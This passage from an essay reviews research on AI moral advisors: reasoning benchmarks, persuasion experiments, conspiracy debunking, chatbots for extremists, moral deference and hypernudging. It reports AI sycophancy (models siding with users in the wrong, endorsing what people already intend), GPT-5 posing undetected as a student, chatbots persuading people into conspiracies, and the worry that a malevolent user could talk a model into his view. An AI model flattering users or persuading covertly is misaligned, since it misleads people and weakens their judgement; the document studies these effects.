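Giubilini and colleagues don't discuss malevolent users. If Paul's hatred were recent, iSAGE could show him how much he had changed and remind him of people he once cared about, which might be the most useful thing any of these systems could do for him. If he had felt this way for years, iSAGE would describe his hatred accurately and might point out that his actions fell short of it. Giubilini and colleagues worry that environmentalists who learned how far they fell short of their ideals might give up, but we would have to hope that Paul did.

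### How chatbots took over the role

While philosophers were designing moral advisors, people began asking general chatbots for moral advice. A few simple tools already existed, such as an app for finding restaurants that served vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. But O'Neill and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no existing system let users tailor recommendations to their moral values in much detail.

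Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that many researchers expected moral reasoning to be hard to build, and thought they would have to program a moral theory into a machine or get it to learn values from people's choices. Instead, companies trained language models on enormous amounts of text, then trained them further to follow instructions and give answers that people rated highly. This turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning. In 2021, Lara suggested that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, might help make SocrAI possible.

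People increasingly rely on language models for moral advice, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning. They also tend to think highly of that advice. In one study that Zhu and Lazar cite, people thought a language model had moral expertise rivalling an expert ethicist's. This doesn't show whether the advice changes what people do.

A chatbot's developer has already trained it to prefer some answers and refuse certain requests, and it doesn't usually begin by asking users to rank their values. It therefore resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, except that a company chooses the filters. Paul would be more likely to get a refusal than a ranking of his options, though he could still lie about his aims.

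Anyone can also turn a chatbot into a rough version of SocrAI by telling it to ask questions. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) tried this with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They gave each model four roles: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor, and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. The models responded to six dilemmas, including one about an employee who had discovered fraud and one about a doctor with one organ for two patients. Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as emotional understanding and willingness to challenge the user.

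The Socratic role had the highest average score, 5.95, compared with 5.64 for the virtue exemplar. But Wu and colleagues multiplied each average by a measure of how even that role's six scores were, which put the virtue exemplar first with 5.36 and the Socratic role third with 4.60. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight evenness gets. One researcher scored most of the conversations alone, and no real person with a dilemma took part. Value neutrality was also one of the six qualities scored. This makes sense for a doctor facing a painful choice, but it would reward the wrong response to Paul.

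### How well do language models reason about morality?

Most tests compare a model's values with those of human populations, according to *Position*. Far fewer check whether the model can identify a moral principle and apply it correctly to a particular case, which is most of an advisor's job.

Galatolo and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called AMAeval. In one of its cases, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model must first turn an abstract value, such as the sanctity of life, into a rule for this situation, then decide whether a possible action follows the rule. The model judges another AI's reasoning in some tasks and produces its own in others.

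The researchers tested 18 openly available models. Qwen 2.5-32B had the best overall score, 62.19, while the smallest Llama model scored 24.53. When Qwen produced its own reasoning, it passed about 97 per cent of the time at applying a rule but only 70 per cent at deriving one from a value. Maria most needs help with this harder step, because she can't tell from "prevent harm" who should see her method. However, a small AI model graded these answers, and it had agreed with human judges only 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also left out reasoning models and commercial chatbots, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

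Zhu and Lazar argue that another pessimistic result, from a benchmark called MoReBench, came largely from the design of the test. Philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and leading models' open-ended answers typically met only 60 to 75 per cent of the checklist. But a sensible answer doesn't mention every relevant point, and the philosophers didn't have to write such answers themselves. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas.

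| Model | Philosophers' points that the model's checklist covered | Score for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' checklists also contained many points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers raised.

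They then found that 44 per cent of the items in the philosophers' checklists were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. After AI models rewrote those items, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that language models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so listing considerations seems fairly easy. The rewriting also made the items more general, which usually makes them easier to satisfy, and GPT-5.4, one of the models being tested, proposed the changes. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't properly test whether a model's final recommendation follows from its reasoning, and that a model might do well on tidy written dilemmas but fail in messier situations.

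Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more sceptical. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and sorted more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Typically, about half of human answers are at stage 4, where people appeal to rules and social order, and only about a fifth are at stages 5 and 6, the highest, where they appeal to abstract principles. Among the models, 86 per cent of answers were at stages 5 and 6, and neither the dilemma nor the instructions made much difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", and suggest that training has taught models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces maturity.

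We would want an advisor to reason better than the average person, so an unusual distribution isn't necessarily a fault. More worryingly, several models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded justifications for choices that better fitted a lower stage. If Maria received such advice, she could study the reasons carefully and still not learn why the model recommended the action. For most models, though, the reasons and the choices broadly matched.

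Other results suggest that models aren't yet the dispassionate observers that Giubilini and Savulescu hoped for. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Maria might therefore get different advice if she mentioned that she had just divorced.

Both sides could be right, because a model can know the relevant considerations and still use them unreliably. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (being able to give them for the right reasons). A model could imitate moral reasoning well without stable commitments. This may not matter much for Maria, as long as the advice is good and she can check the argument.

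*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. That flexibility would help an advisor serve both Catholics and utilitarians, but it could also let a malevolent user like Paul, who conceals his purpose and argues well, talk the model into reasoning from his point of view. None of the six imaginary users in Wu and colleagues' test was malevolent. A useful test would include users like Paul and measure how often models end up helping them.

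## Do AI advisors change what people judge and what they do?

An AI that argues for a moral view can shift the judgements people report, and the shift can last for weeks. An AI instructed to persuade can also get people to give money to charity. Ordinary AI advice seems less powerful. In one careful test, people who discussed a donation with a chatbot thought highly of its advice but gave no more than people who got no advice. Nobody has tested an AI advisor on people who already intend mass harm.

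### Moral judgements

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One argued from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold even when breaking them would do more good, and the other from utilitarianism. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

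A simple count of answers would be hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may feel strongly that killing is wrong, or may just not care much about the five. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm overall, so utilitarianism accepts it and deontology rejects it. In the other ten, the act does too little good and both theories reject it. Let I be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories disagree, and C the share when they agree. The utilitarian score U and the deontological score D are then

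U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 50 per cent of the acts when the theories disagree and 90 per cent when they agree has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Straight after the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D and 0.98 lower on U than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. These differences are still substantial, but the final test reused the dilemmas people had discussed with the AI, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. The analysis excluded another 34 people who did not complete all three stages.

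The second experiment tested whether the change carried over to other questions. After judging the dilemmas alone or with one of the chatbots, 274 Americans rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce. The deontological chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations compared with judging alone, and people with higher D scores were less favourable to nearly all the policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontologists worry more about doing harm than about allowing it, so they prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot raised U by 0.67 standard deviations, but this increase had no consistent effect on policy views.

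The unpopular policies included government surveillance and quarantine enforcement. An advisor that taught people to respect moral rules might therefore make them less willing to accept some of the measures governments would use against a catastrophic attack. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, not to moral scores. Something else about the people or the conversations could explain why high scores were correlated with opposition to the policies.

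### Quality of reasoning

People can reach the same verdict for better reasons, which is what Lara hopes SocrAI would help them do. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, studied reasoning separately from verdicts. They asked 217 university students how to program a self-driving car for an unavoidable crash. The car could swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course and protect the passenger, or choose at random. The students answered alone, discussed it in groups of three for ten minutes, then answered alone again.

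In about two-thirds of the groups, one of the three members was GPT-5 posing as a student. It was either supportive (friendly and looking for agreement) or contrarian (questioning what the others said). Fewer than 30 per cent of the students in these groups identified the AI.

The researchers scored each student on the share of their claims that came with a reason or a qualification. The average was 0.86 in groups with a supportive AI, 0.77 with a contrarian AI and 0.76 with only humans. The supportive AI led students to back up or qualify about one more claim in every ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that improvement runs from 0.01 to 0.18, so the true effect could be tiny.

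The score also doesn't measure whether a reason is good. "Save the passenger, because he paid for the car" counts as a claim with a reason. The students' scores come from conversations that included the AI. When they explained their answers alone afterwards, their reasoning had become only slightly more complex, and their final choices depended mainly on what they had thought at the start.

This is only modestly encouraging for SocrAI. The contrarian AI, which came closest to SocrAI's method of testing people's answers, made no detectable difference to the score. However, Lara expects people to improve through long practice, and a ten-minute discussion can't test that.

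### Giving away real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, used a decision that could cost people money, unlike answering a hypothetical dilemma. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisors.

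People who talked to the AI pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a human and £30.40 for those who had no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results are compatible with the AI changing the average pledge by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 relative to no advice, so it is unlikely that the AI made people much more generous.

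The participants nevertheless rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by between 0.9 and 1 standard deviation on each measure. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisors. It was also more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for its recommendations.

When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the AI adapted to the views of the people it was talking to. It endorsed what they were inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisors.

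### Why one chatbot changed minds and the other didn't change donations

Lyu and colleagues found that a chatbot could shift people's moral views for weeks, while Maier and colleagues found that one did not change people's donations. Two differences between the experiments could each explain the different results. Lyu and colleagues gave their chatbots a theory to argue for, whereas Maier and colleagues told theirs only to discuss the decision. Participants also lost nothing by agreeing with the chatbots in the first experiment, but generosity could cost them real money in the second.

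Another experiment helps separate them, because it combined real money with an AI instructed to persuade. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Beforehand, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to persuade them by explaining what donations achieve. Others talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and a control group discussed a neutral topic.

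| | Lyu and colleagues | Maier and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's instructions | Argue from one moral theory | Discuss the donation | Persuade the person to donate |
| Length | 20 dilemmas, about 49 exchanges per person | One chat of about 4 minutes | One chat of about 10 minutes |
| Cost of being moved | None | Part of a possible £97 prize | Part of a £1 bonus |
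| Immediate effect | 0.67 to 0.98 standard deviations | None detectable | 21p more than the control group |
| Later effect | 0.53 to 0.73 standard deviations after two weeks | No follow-up | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

The canvassers raised donations by only about 7p, a third as much as the AI did. So an AI can change what people do even when the stakes are real. Whether the AI is told to persuade probably matters more, although people may also give away part of £1 more readily than part of £97.

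This is a problem for the advisors that philosophers have proposed. Giubilini and Savulescu want an advisor that applies its user's own values, so it would resemble the accommodating chatbot in the lottery experiment more than the fundraiser. An advisor may need a goal chosen by someone other than its user to change conduct reliably, and that goal could be bad. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

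Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in conduct. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But across 15 versions of the AI in the first study, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing.

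The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it changed behaviour mainly among people who did. This makes sense, because someone who already agrees may only need prompting to act. So we can't assume that a chatbot that softens a hostile person's opinions would also change what that person does.

### Do people trust AI advice, and does it matter?

Most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), but a study at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found they feel more positive about it once they see how good it can be. Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor, used to love "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column, but stopped reading it after he and two colleagues ran an experiment in 2023.

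The lottery experiment fits this pattern, since the participants thought well of the AI after talking to it. But it also shows that people can trust an advisor without changing what they do. A 2025 study by Luettgau and others found that many people say they follow personal advice from AI, but we can't tell from such reports how many would have done the same thing without it.

Knowing that advice comes from a machine may matter less than we might expect. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other doubtful ideas about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a person. In the lottery experiment, only 64 per cent of people with a human advisor believed that their advisor was human, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive them. The main results stayed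 the same when the researchers looked only at those who believed it.

These findings come from conversations about facts and about one donation, so they may not apply to moral advice in general. Whether loyalty should outweigh honesty is much harder to check than a claim about the Moon landing, so people may rely more on their opinion of the advisor when the question is moral. That opinion may be unreliable. In the lottery experiment, people who found their advisor more agreeable and reassuring also tended to find it less manipulative.

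### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some of the evidence most relevant to catastrophic misuse comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, because such false beliefs can motivate killers. The man who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 believed that a Jewish refugee charity was bringing invaders into the United States.

Many psychologists long thought that evidence had little effect on committed believers in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) proposed that earlier attempts might have failed because the corrections weren't detailed or personal enough. A believer may know hundreds of supposed facts about the collapse of the World Trade Center, and an AI can answer nearly all of them, which is more than most sceptics could do. In the experiments, fairly short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief by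 about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024).

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment in two studies with a total of 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and discussing the theory with an AI again reduced belief substantially. The first study used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the second study, a control group discussed an irrelevant topic with the AI, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, so that the researchers could check whether belief would have fallen anyway. The researchers measured belief straight after the conversation, so the studies don't show how long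 the effect lasts.

To find out why the conversations work, Costello and colleagues changed one feature at a time. The effect remained when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or halved the length of its answers. It also remained when they replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

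Conversation may still make an AI more persuasive on other subjects. On British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a fixed message from one. That would fit the idea that people need answers to their own reasons, which a fixed message can't provide.

The method also works on some hateful beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief in it. This is encouraging because such theories are centuries old and are often part of people's religious or political identity. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same technique can also persuade people to believe conspiracy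 theories.

### Did support for violence fall?

A false belief is dangerous mainly if it leads to violence, and only one of these experiments measured support for violence directly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment ran within two weeks of the shooting, when the AI had few facts to work with. The first included 472 believers and the second 1,042.

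The debunking conversation with the AI reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an irrelevant conversation. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers also asked whether political violence and intimidation were justified. The average answer was 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking conversation and 12.0 after the irrelevant one.

This result shows that people can become less convinced of a conspiracy without any measurable change in their views on violence. It leaves open whether AI can reduce support for violence, because most participants already opposed it and their scores had little room to fall. To test that, researchers would need to recruit people who support violence to begin with.

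Costello and colleagues also looked for longer-lasting effects. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. People who had talked to the debunking AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no difference a month later to beliefs about a new mass shooting at a church in Michigan. It seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

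More people abandoned the study when the AI challenged their beliefs. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, 3 out of the group that had an irrelevant conversation, and none out of the group that only read a list of facts. The debunking group was about twice as large as each of the others, which explains only a little of the gap. The researchers sensibly assumed that the conversation had not changed the dropouts' beliefs, and the main effects remained, but a programme can't help people who leave it.

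### How quickly do the effects fade?

Persuasion on political issues can fade a great deal within a year. In their studies of attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after they had talked to an AI about a British policy. The AI had moved their opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points remained, a drop of 85 per cent. The AI still did better than human persuaders, who had no detectable effect left.

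Over shorter periods, the results look stronger. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that an AI made Americans' views on support for Ukraine more moderate. Chatbots reduced polarisation across two experiments, with 811 and 838 people, and some of the effects lasted at least a month. The AI did about as well as a written text or humans with a financial incentive to persuade. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 Americans, reports that the benefits depend on how the conversation is designed, and warns against treating AI dialogue as a "silver bullet".

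Someone who uses an AI advisor every day might keep getting the benefit, but none of these experiments tested that. A temporary effect could still help prevent an attack if it got a person through a crisis. It would help much less against someone who spends years preparing a pathogen, because he could return to his plan after the effect faded.

### People who didn't sign up for an experiment

Nearly all participants in these studies were volunteers who knew they would be paid. The psychologists who ran the 2024 experiments recognised the problem, writing that it was "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk to a chatbot, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

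Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested a chatbot on Reddit users whose comments had been removed for insults, threats or other abuse. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite these users, and paid no one to take part. About 12 per cent of those invited agreed, which gave 893 participants. Some talked with the chatbot, which encouraged them to reflect on how they behaved online, while a control group of participants had no conversation.

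Many of the conversations went surprisingly well. One user admitted that he had grown up believing that "if you're not pushing back, you're losing", and others thanked the chatbot for its advice. About a fifth involved hostility, and another user asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" An open invitation to talk about online behaviour led to much more reflection than a question about the offending comment, but fewer people accepted it (9 per cent compared with 20 per cent).

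The researchers found no significant change over the following month in how abusive the users' comments were or how often moderators removed them. Users who had reflected on their behaviour while talking to the chatbot didn't improve noticeably more than those who hadn't. The users with the worst records were the most likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models might do better. Still, the test was more realistic than a paid survey, because it measured what people did when they had no reason to please a researcher. The result suggests a chatbot can get an offender to say the right things without changing his behavior.

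### Chatbots for violent extremists

Some organisations that work with extremists are now considering chatbots. These might reach people who are becoming radicalised online and would never contact a counsellor, and might then encourage them to meet one. TU Vienna researcher Kevin Marc Blasiak calls the benefits of chatbots in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE) "largely empirically untested" in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (2026).

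The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They also worried that people would see a secret or pushy chatbot as surveillance. Someone who found out that the person they had confided in was an AI might never ask for help again. The hidden AI that helped students discuss a self-driving car would therefore be a poor model for a programme with extremists, even if it worked at first.

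### People already intent on mass harm

No study has tested whether an AI advisor can change the plans of someone who already intends to kill large numbers of people, and these experiments probably didn't include such a person by chance. Together, they had a little over 100,000 participants. If Bostrom's guess that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual is right, and the participants were typical of the population, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of them belonged to it.

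Facts and arguments produced most of the effect in the conspiracy experiments, which suggests that an AI is most likely to influence potential attackers whose plans rest on a factual mistake, such as the belief that a minority secretly controls the world. It would have much less to correct in someone who understands the facts and wants to kill everyone. It could challenge his values, and the deontological chatbot did strengthen people's aversion to causing harm, but those people were ordinary volunteers judging imaginary cases.

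Low uptake would limit an AI advisor as much as it would limit a drug. If 12 per cent of the 8,000 potential attackers agreed to talk to it, the same share as on Reddit, and it permanently changed the minds of half of them, 7,520 would remain, and the risk in the log-uniform model would fall by about 0.7 per cent. Both assumptions are probably generous, since the most abusive Reddit users were the most hostile and the effects of persuasion usually fade.

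## How could an AI moral advisor fail its users?

An AI moral advisor could fail even people who want its help. They might obey it without understanding why, or ignore any advice they disliked. It might flatter them, or spread its maker's mistakes to everyone who used it. The evidence is strongest for flattery, whose effects researchers have measured in experiments. The other worries rest mostly on philosophical argument and comparisons with other technologies.

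### Obeying without understanding

Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because of who or what gave it, without grasping the reasons. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) contrasts it with "inspiration". If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she has found out for herself. She believes the same thing either way, but when she defers, her belief is only as reliable as Rahij. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells its users what to do, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about.

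Their main objection to deference, like Lara's, is that it doesn't pass on understanding. Someone who knows that an act is wrong, but not why, will struggle with a new case because they have no reason to apply to it. Suppose that Maria, the virologist with a hazardous method, obeys an advisor that tells her to share it only with vetted vaccine makers. If one of them then asks to pass it on to a university, and she can't reach the advisor, she is no better prepared to decide than she was before she consulted it. Landes and colleagues also cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe their community the use of their own moral judgement. A society corrects its mistakes partly because many people think about them, and people who merely obey leave that thinking to others.

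People who relied on an advisor for years might also lose moral skills they once had. The evidence is indirect. Landes and colleagues cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory, but they mention that professional Go players improved after observing how AI systems played. The effect may depend on whether people study the machine's choices or just follow them.

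Some people seem to simply follow an AI's moral advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI, describes users who asked whether they or their partners had behaved badly, received a confident verdict and appeared to accept it without any reasoning of their own. They often came back for more validation about the same situation. These were severe cases, so they don't show how common such deference is, and a transcript can't show what someone thought after closing the chat.

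Landes and colleagues recommend advisors that ask questions, such as SocrAI, Lara's Socratic assistant. But a question like "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as a command because the right answer is obvious. Users must also think the questions are worth their time. In one example, Sonja laughs when Rahij jokes that she should check her statistics, but she checks them when a colleague with statistical training asks the same thing. SocrAI would need enough standing for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they treated every hint as an order. It would also have to compete with assistants that save people the effort of thinking, which is why most people want an assistant.

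Landes and colleagues want people to become better moral agents, and they say explicitly that the test is not whether people do the right thing. That is the test when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, but an attacker who gave up his plan only because a chatbot told him to would hold back only as long as he trusted the chatbot.

### Would it be better to change the brain?

In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, the legal scholar John Danaher argues for prioritising internal over external enhancement, although an app seems less threatening than a drug because people can ignore it. By internal enhancement he means directly altering the brain, for example with a hormone or an implant. External enhancement changes something outside the brain, and he concentrates on smart devices and algorithms. He assumes for the sake of argument that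 both kinds improve behaviour.

Danaher argues that democratic decisions are legitimate partly because citizens and legislators can understand the reasons for them and contribute their own. A bracelet that gave legislators an electric shock whenever they were about to vote for an unjust law would make them vote correctly without knowing why. A drug that made them more sensitive to other people's suffering might help them notice something they had overlooked, and they might go on noticing it in later debates. Danaher expects external devices to become more like the bracelet, because they recommend actions using algorithms that hardly anyone can inspect. He thinks people would become complacent, then less able to judge for themselves.

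Danaher is comparing a sophisticated drug with a crude gadget. He accepts that a digital assistant could give its users arguments, as a book by the philosopher Peter Singer does, and says there could be no real objection to one that did. But he doubts that people would choose it over one that did the thinking for them. *Internal and External Moral Enhancements*, a reply to Danaher, argues that he needs finer distinctions between types of enhancement. That seems right, since SocrAI is more like a good teacher than a shock bracelet. Chatbots also already give arguments, whereas no known drug does what Danaher's imaginary one does. His prediction about complacency is still a reasonable worry about chatbots, but it isn't a reason to prefer drugs.

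### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved 48 per cent more often than human advisors. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models also approved of 47 per cent of actions that involved things like deception, forgery and harm to others.

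Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in the US to test how this approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

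| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of letters after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after approval. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

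Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made people more likely to think they were right. Making a chatbot sound colder or labelling its advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not help much. People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to ask the same advisor again. Some called the advisor "objective" or "fair".

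The experiments had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them.

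The models were also from the GPT-4o period. OpenAI has since admitted that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it was working on safeguards, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. But in the lottery experiment, the much newer ChatGPT-5.5 still usually endorsed what people were already inclined to do.

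Sycophancy affects political views too. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues report that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The topics included gun control and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The attitudes changed because of the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts, while its validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An advisor that stopped flattering users could therefore still mislead them by leaving out evidence for the other side.

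Developers can reduce sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an AI's ordinary behaviour with three personas, two sycophantic and one "objective". One test presented each of 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side. The more sycophantic persona told both sides that they had done nothing wrong in 63 per cent of the disputes, and the milder one did so in 41 per cent. Another test challenged the AI's answers to questions that had a correct answer. After the challenge, the objective persona was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary AI and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic persona.

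The harder problem is commercial, because companies train models partly on users' ratings and users rate flattery highly. Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will solve this, and suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before releasing them.

### Who chooses the values?

Whoever trains a widely used advisor can influence the morals of many people at once. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards whichever moral theory a chatbot argued for. If an advisor had a billion users and changed the minds of 1 per cent of them, ten million people would hold a different view. O'Neill and colleagues think outside influence is inescapable, even when an advisor is supposed to follow its user's own values.

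An advisor's influence could also be hard to notice. Lara warns about "hypernudging", in which an AI learns from a person's past choices and keeps adjusting how it presents options to make the one its designer prefers more attractive. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) adds that only governments or large companies could afford to build a general advisor, and that a state might use one to keep people's moral judgements in line with an official standard. This would be gentler than putting drugs in the water supply, and probably much easier to introduce.

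An advisor could do great harm even if its makers meant well, because its users would all make the same mistakes. Suppose a billion people face a moral question and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. About 100 million will be wrong, and the other 900 million can argue with them. If they all follow one advisor that is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, the average number of mistakes is the same, but on one question in ten the whole billion will be wrong, with nobody left to object. In Bostrom's example of an action that devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it, independent mistakes at this rate would almost never reach half, while shared mistakes would reach it 10 per cent of the time.

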